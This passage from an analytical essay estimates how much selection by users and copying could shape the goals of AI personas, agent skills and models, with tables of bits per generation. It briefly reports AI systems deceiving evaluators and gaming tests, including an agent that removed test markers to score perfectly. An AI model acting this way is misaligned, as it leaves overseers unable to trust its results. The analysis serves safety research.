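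Harris's model weakens Boudry and Friederich's argument that an AI system would need selfish motives before it tried to deceive its breeders, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. In the model, a program needs no motive. It only has to produce work that evaluators overrate and pass that tendency on to its successors. Boudry and Friederich also expect developers to notice such traits and select against them, but developers can do this only if their tests reveal the deception. Boudry has more recently argued that AI companies do find such behaviour and retrain their models to remove it, so deception lowers fitness overall. Harris's model can't be used to test whether companies find enough deception for this to be true, because it assumes that deception raises fitness.

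Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective performance at a well-defined computational task, rather than on human judgement, and limiting the fitness any program can gain. Programs would then gain no advantage from misleading people. But high average fitness would not guarantee safety if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe. The model also leaves out communication between programs and any adjustment of their designs in response to what people do.

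A system can still exploit an objective score without fooling a person, as Composer did with its broken tool calls. Objective scores are also hard to apply to personas and agent set-ups that spread among users. People often share these because they like them, and there may be no task with a checkable answer that could replace their judgement.

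## The cases compared and an estimate for deployed AI

When users decide which personas and agent set-ups survive, the speed of the process depends on how often they choose, how consistent their choices are, and what writes the new versions. The cases so far differ widely on all three. The bits in the table are upper limits, calculated from how many variants competed for each place.

| Case | Selection events | Bits, at most | Variation | Selection | Length | Result |
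|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria that feed on citrate | 31,000 generations | Unknown | Blind | Undirected | 15 years | New ability in 1 of 12 populations |
| EQU in digital organisms | 111 changes in one lineage | Unknown | Blind | Rewards set by researchers | About 16,000 generations | New ability in 23 of 50 populations |
| Self-copying language models | 2 variants that took over | 13 | Blind | Undirected | 16 generations | Exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% |
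| Block-catching controller | 107 choices of one in 20 | 316 to 462 | Blind | Directed | 1.25 hours | A very narrow optimizer |
| Picbreeder's Skull | 74 choices of one in 15 | 289 | Blind | Undirected | 74 generations | An image nobody had aimed for |
| Sorting methods passed between people | 11 choices of a teacher from eight | 33 | Guided | Undirected | 12 generations | A rare good method became common |
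| Simulated market with fines | 18.5 replacements | 37 | Guided | Payment rule set by researchers | 25 rounds | Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% |
| Prompts revised by ReAPO | 5 revisions and a final choice | 7.6 | Guided | Directed | 5 rounds | HotpotQA score rose from 39% to 68% |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix program | 15 changes | 200 | Guided | Directed | Thousands of candidates | A better search program |
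| Spiral personas | Unknown | Unknown | Guided | Undirected | About four months | Many similar personas, no measured gain |
| Cursor's Tab model | 33 million responses per version | 33 million per version | Gradient descent | Directed | 2 hours per version | Fewer suggestions, more often accepted |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million attempts | 5.3 million | Gradient descent | Directed | Unknown | A reasoning model |

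Where blind variation built something complicated, partial success usually paid, as it did for the controller, the digital organisms and Picbreeder's images.

The cases differ most in where the content of the result came from. With blind variation, selection had to supply nearly all of it. The controller takes at most 229 bits to specify, and selection supplied more than that. With guided variation, the result contained far more than selection could have supplied. In the market, the 37 bits from selection couldn't specify even one phrase of the final prompts. The tasks in the table are too different for a fair test of speed. FunSearch gives a cleaner comparison, because its random edits still fell short after 50 million programs on a problem that its language model solved.

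Only the controller became an optimizer during a measured run of selection. In the prompt experiments, the model that acted on the prompts was flexible from the start.

### Variation among published models

Models that developers adapt from one another also vary in a consistent direction. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models for others to use and modify. It compared the details listed for each model, such as its licence, languages and task. The licence changed between the original model and the adapted one in 15 per cent of cases, and the task changed in 23 per cent.

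Laufer and colleagues found that two children of the same model differed less from each other than from their parent. Random changes would have produced the opposite pattern, so the children must have tended to change in the same ways. A single ordering of the 20 most common licences, running roughly from restrictive to permissive, accounted for 84 per cent of licence changes. The descriptions also became shorter, and about 30 per cent of those for derived models contained wording that suggests a program wrote them.

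A trait can therefore become common among AI systems because developers keep introducing it, even if models with the trait leave no more descendants than others. The study covers labels and documentation, so it doesn't show whether the models' abilities or goals drift in the same way.

### How much learning speeds up adaptation

Lo and Zhao compare three ways for a population to adapt after its environment changes. In Darwinian adaptation, behaviour is fixed at birth and only the mix of lineages changes. In Lamarckian adaptation, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned. In agent-directed adaptation, individuals generate several variants of themselves, keep the one an evaluator rates best, and then learn as well.

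Every individual in the model chooses between two actions, and in each generation only one action succeeds. Individuals that chose the other leave no offspring. If action A succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose A. A lineage whose members all chose the likelier action would die out the first time it failed. A lineage in which a fraction f choose A loses

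p ln(p/f) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−f))

nats of growth per generation compared with the best lineage. Lo and Zhao call this loss "growth regret". It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the environment and the behaviour.

In their main example, p changes from 0.4 to 0.6, and one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. The others lose 0.081 nats per generation, so the adapted lineage grows about 8 per cent faster than they do. It needs roughly 114 generations (ln(10,000)/0.081) to match them in number. Each further tenfold reduction in its starting share adds about 28 generations, so the delay has no upper limit. If no individual has the right behaviour at the start, selection cannot produce it, because the model leaves out mutation.

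Learning removes this delay because the other lineage can improve without waiting to be replaced. The table gives the average number of generations needed to cut growth regret by 99 per cent in Lo and Zhao's simulations:

| Mechanism | Generations |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian, closing a tenth of the gap per generation | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 |

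The ranking depends on a condition. Let λ be the share of the remaining gap that learning closes in each generation, and Δ the initial growth regret of the old behaviour. Learning beats selection in the long run if

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ),

which is 7.8 per cent in the example. The condition matters less when the best behaviour starts out rare. With λ at only 5 per cent, Lamarckian adaptation would still need only about 45 generations to cut the regret by 99 per cent, because selection spends so long waiting for the adapted lineage to grow.

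With a mistaken evaluator, more search only brings agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, and natural selection may take a very long time to correct the population. Suppose the evaluator steers behaviour towards 0.55 when the best value is 0.6. A lineage with the correct evaluator grows only about 0.5 per cent faster than the others. Starting from one in 10,000, it would need about 1,800 generations to match the others in number. A nearly correct evaluator does less harm per generation than a bad one, but the harm lasts much longer.

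Lo and Zhao give a real example of a mistaken evaluator. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score on a test for invented tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

The ranking is partly built into the model, because learning and new variants always move towards the target, whereas real rewrites often make a prompt worse. The model also represents behaviour as a single number, so it can describe how a population adjusts an existing behaviour but not how it would build a complicated new one.

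### Choosing the numbers for shared text

Agent skills provide the best field data for an estimate. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads when a task needs it. Developers share skills by copying them between project repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting site. *GitSkills* (2026) counts 3.8 million skill files on GitHub in July 2026, about nine months after the format appeared. Those files have 1.88 million distinct contents.

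**Generation time.** Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, used the repositories' histories to date about 2.2 million occasions on which a repository acquired a skill. A skill with guidelines for web design reached 972 repositories over 12 generations of copies. The data cover ten months, so its generations lasted 25 days or less on average. This skill was unusually successful, and most copies were never copied again. The number of generations is uncertain because Seddik's method tends to credit large catalogues as the source of a copy. Where installation software had recorded the true source, the method identified it only 26.7 per cent of the time. A popular prompt or persona could spread faster, so the estimate uses generation times of 25 days, one week and one day.

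The **fraction kept** depends on how many versions a person compares, probably between two and twenty, so the estimate uses a half, a fifth and a twentieth.

**Noise.** Many choices have little to do with what a text does. Seddik found that developers mostly copy whole catalogues or bundles of skills. If a developer picks one of twenty bundles, each with ten skills that vary independently, the choice supplies at most 0.43 bits per skill on average.

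Facebook posts give a similar figure. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) followed thousands of texts that users copied into their own posts between 2009 and 2011, when the site had no button for sharing them. Some versions challenged readers to copy the text, for example by saying that 95% of them wouldn't. These versions averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 for all versions. This 56 per cent advantage supplies at most 0.64 bits of information about whether a text contains such a challenge.

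The estimate assumes that a share a of choices follows one consistent preference and the rest are random. If people keep a fraction f, each generation then supplies

(a + (1−a)f) log₂(a/f + 1 − a) + (1−a)(1−f) log₂(1−a) bits.

With a at one half and f at one fifth, this is 0.55 bits, close to both field figures.

**Copying fidelity.** In one widely shared Facebook text about health care, 89 per cent of copies were exact. If each of the other 11 per cent destroyed a tenth of what selection had built up, the average loss would be about 1 per cent per copy. The estimate uses losses of 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent per copy. If each generation adds b bits and each copy loses a share d of the total, a lineage can hold at most about b/d bits.

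| | Cautious | Central | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation time | 25 days | 1 week | 1 day |
| Fraction kept | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/20 |
| Choices that follow a consistent preference | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Bits added per generation | 0.007 | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| Bits added per year, before losses | 0.1 | 29 | 477 |
| Loss per copy | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Bits held after one year | 0.06 | 22 | 400 |
| Most the lineage can ever hold | 0.07 | 55 | 1,300 |

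The range is very wide because the uncertainties multiply. Even the central case may be optimistic for skills, since better versions often fail to displace worse ones. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for skills that were copies or adaptations of each other. In the families of related skills they analysed by name, a higher-quality version had superseded 67 per cent of the skills. But according to Seddik, only 20.9 per cent of copies follow a later edit of their source, which leaves many users with the old version.

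Whole models have much longer generations. If the public favours one model in five to twenty, and developers build the next version from it one to five times a year, a lineage of models would gain between 2.3 and 22 bits a year. Training on user ratings supplies far more bits, but it is directed selection.

### Why more users help only slowly

Along one lineage, doubling the number of versions that compete for a place adds at most one bit per generation, so twenty million competitors can add at most about 24 bits per generation. The benefit from Lo and Zhao's search term is also logarithmic at best, growing in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n for n variants, which is roughly ln n.

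A larger population helps much more with finding rare texts, which have to appear before selection can favour them. If one text in a million has a certain trait, a group of 1,000 versions will probably contain none with it, while 1.88 million independently written skills would contain about two.

Mixing texts can also help, much as recombination does in living populations. In the Facebook data, 144 texts had versions with the "won't… will" challenge. In 102 of these, the person who introduced the challenge had already used it in another text or had a friend who had.

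### What the bits would have to pay for

A capable optimizer built from nothing would need far more bits than these lineages can hold. Hintze's smallest self-copying program, which defines and trains a tiny language model, is 1,791 bytes, or about 14,000 bits. A somewhat longer program could probably train a capable model if someone supplied the text and the computers. Without that help, selection would have to specify the trained weights. At 2 bits per weight, the 0.6 billion weights of Qwen3-0.6B come to 1.2 billion bits.

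Giving an existing model a goal takes much less selection. A few hundred tokens can describe a goal in detail. At about three bits per token, Ord's estimate for most of pretraining, specifying 300 tokens exactly takes about 900 bits. But the exact wording rarely matters, because many texts describe the same goal. If one in a thousand texts from the rewriting model contains the goal, picking it out takes about ten bits, and if one in a million does, about twenty.

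| Result | Bits needed | Cautious | Central | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal found in one text in a thousand | 10 | Never | 20 weeks | 8 days |
| Goal found in one text in a million | 20 | Never | 45 weeks | 15 days |
| Exact wording of a 300-token text | 900 | Never | Never | 3 years |
| Program that trains a tiny model | 14,000 | Never | Never | Never |
| Weights of a very small language model | 1.2 billion | Never | Never | Never |

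"Never" means that copying losses would cancel the gains before the lineage held enough bits. With perfect copying, the 14,000-bit program would take about 500 years in the central case and 30 in the generous one. The weights would take 42 million years in the central case and 2.5 million in the generous one. At one generation a week, Boudry's "thousands of generations of blind selection" for a drive such as dominance would take at least 19 years. The times for a goal are much shorter only because a model already writes texts that contain the goal.

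Training experiments also suggest that a few bits can redirect abilities a capable model already has. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 numbers in a model with 7.6 billion weights. The numbers took up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, and raised the model's average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent. Larger models needed smaller changes to get most of the available improvement. However, the experiment changed how well the model did mathematics, not its goals.

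### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows how the central case changes when only one assumption does:

| Change | Time to hold 10 bits | Most the lineage can ever hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 weeks | 55 bits |
| One generation a day | 20 days | 55 bits |
| People keep one in twenty | 8 weeks | 131 bits |
| People keep one in two | 75 weeks | 19 bits |
| Only a quarter of choices are consistent | 2 years | 15 bits |
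| Each copy loses 10% | Never | 5.5 bits |
| Each copy loses 50% | Never | 1.1 bits |

Faster copying produces the result sooner but doesn't raise the limit. Copying losses have the largest effect, so it matters a lot whether users paste a text or ask a model to rewrite it. If the model removes the goal half the time when rewriting, the lineage would stay at about one bit, however popular the goal was. If the model tends to add the goal, the goal could spread without any selection.

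Consistency is nearly as important and harder to predict. Users may disagree about which answers are useful but all respond to the same emotional appeal. A goal that makes people want to keep a persona could then be selected more consistently than one that makes the persona better at its work.

### What counting bits leaves out

The most serious objection to this method is that bits measure how precisely selection must specify a result, not how hard the result is to find. An eight-character password made of random letters and spaces takes 38 bits to specify. If each correct character earned a reward, repeatedly choosing the best of twenty guesses could find the password within a few dozen rounds. But a lock opens only for the complete password, so finding it takes about 140 billion guesses on average.

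The computer scientist Leslie Valiant made this point precisely in 2009 with a mathematical theory of what evolution can learn. In his theory, a population makes small changes to a rule and keeps those that do well on a sample of cases. A class of rules is evolvable if the effort needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains that the evolvable classes are exactly those that can be learned using only measurements of how closely a proposed rule's answers correlate with the right ones.

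This excludes some very short rules. For example, a lamp might be connected to an unknown subset of 100 switches and light when an odd number of the connected switches are on. Specifying which switches are connected takes only 100 bits. But on random settings, every wrong guess predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time, even if it is wrong about only one switch, so selection can't favor guesses that are closer to the rule. These rules are called parity functions, and *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (2009) recounts Valiant's proof that they can't evolve, however the population represents them. The central case would add 100 bits in three and a half years if copying were perfect, but blind selection might need around 10³⁰ guesses to find this rule.

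Someone who could see the settings could easily solve the same puzzle. Recording whether the lamp was lit for a little over 100 random settings usually gives enough information to work out the connections by solving equations. A language model that reads its failures has a similar advantage over selection by score, which is one reason written traces help so much in prompt evolution.

The training result is weak evidence for the same reason. Morris and colleagues' change holds only 208 bits, but a run on their simpler set of problems used 90,000 pass/fail attempts to find a change of that size. Those attempts could have supplied over 400 times as many bits as the change can store, and gradient descent already gave the search a direction.

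Guided variation creates the opposite problem, because a model can supply in one step what selection would need centuries to add. The table gives "never" for the 14,000-bit program, but seven of the models Hintze tested wrote a program of that kind within five attempts when given a report on each failure. The estimate for building an optimizer from nothing is therefore a poor guide to when capable new agents will appear, since people can ask a model to write one, in which case selection contributes almost nothing.

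The estimate still holds as a limit on what selection itself can contribute. Given that limit, people who copy and drop texts are very unlikely to build a capable optimizer through selection alone. The objection about difficulty strengthens this conclusion, because real searches waste many of their bits. The estimates of when selection could make a rare goal common in a lineage are much less certain. They give the earliest possible dates and assume that partial versions of the goal already help a text spread.

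The most useful number to measure is therefore how often a model writes a goal without any selection, which can change the estimate completely. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 96 per cent of the fresh texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues requested from Kimi K2.5. Making those themes universal would take only 0.06 bits of selection, so the central case would need less than one generation.
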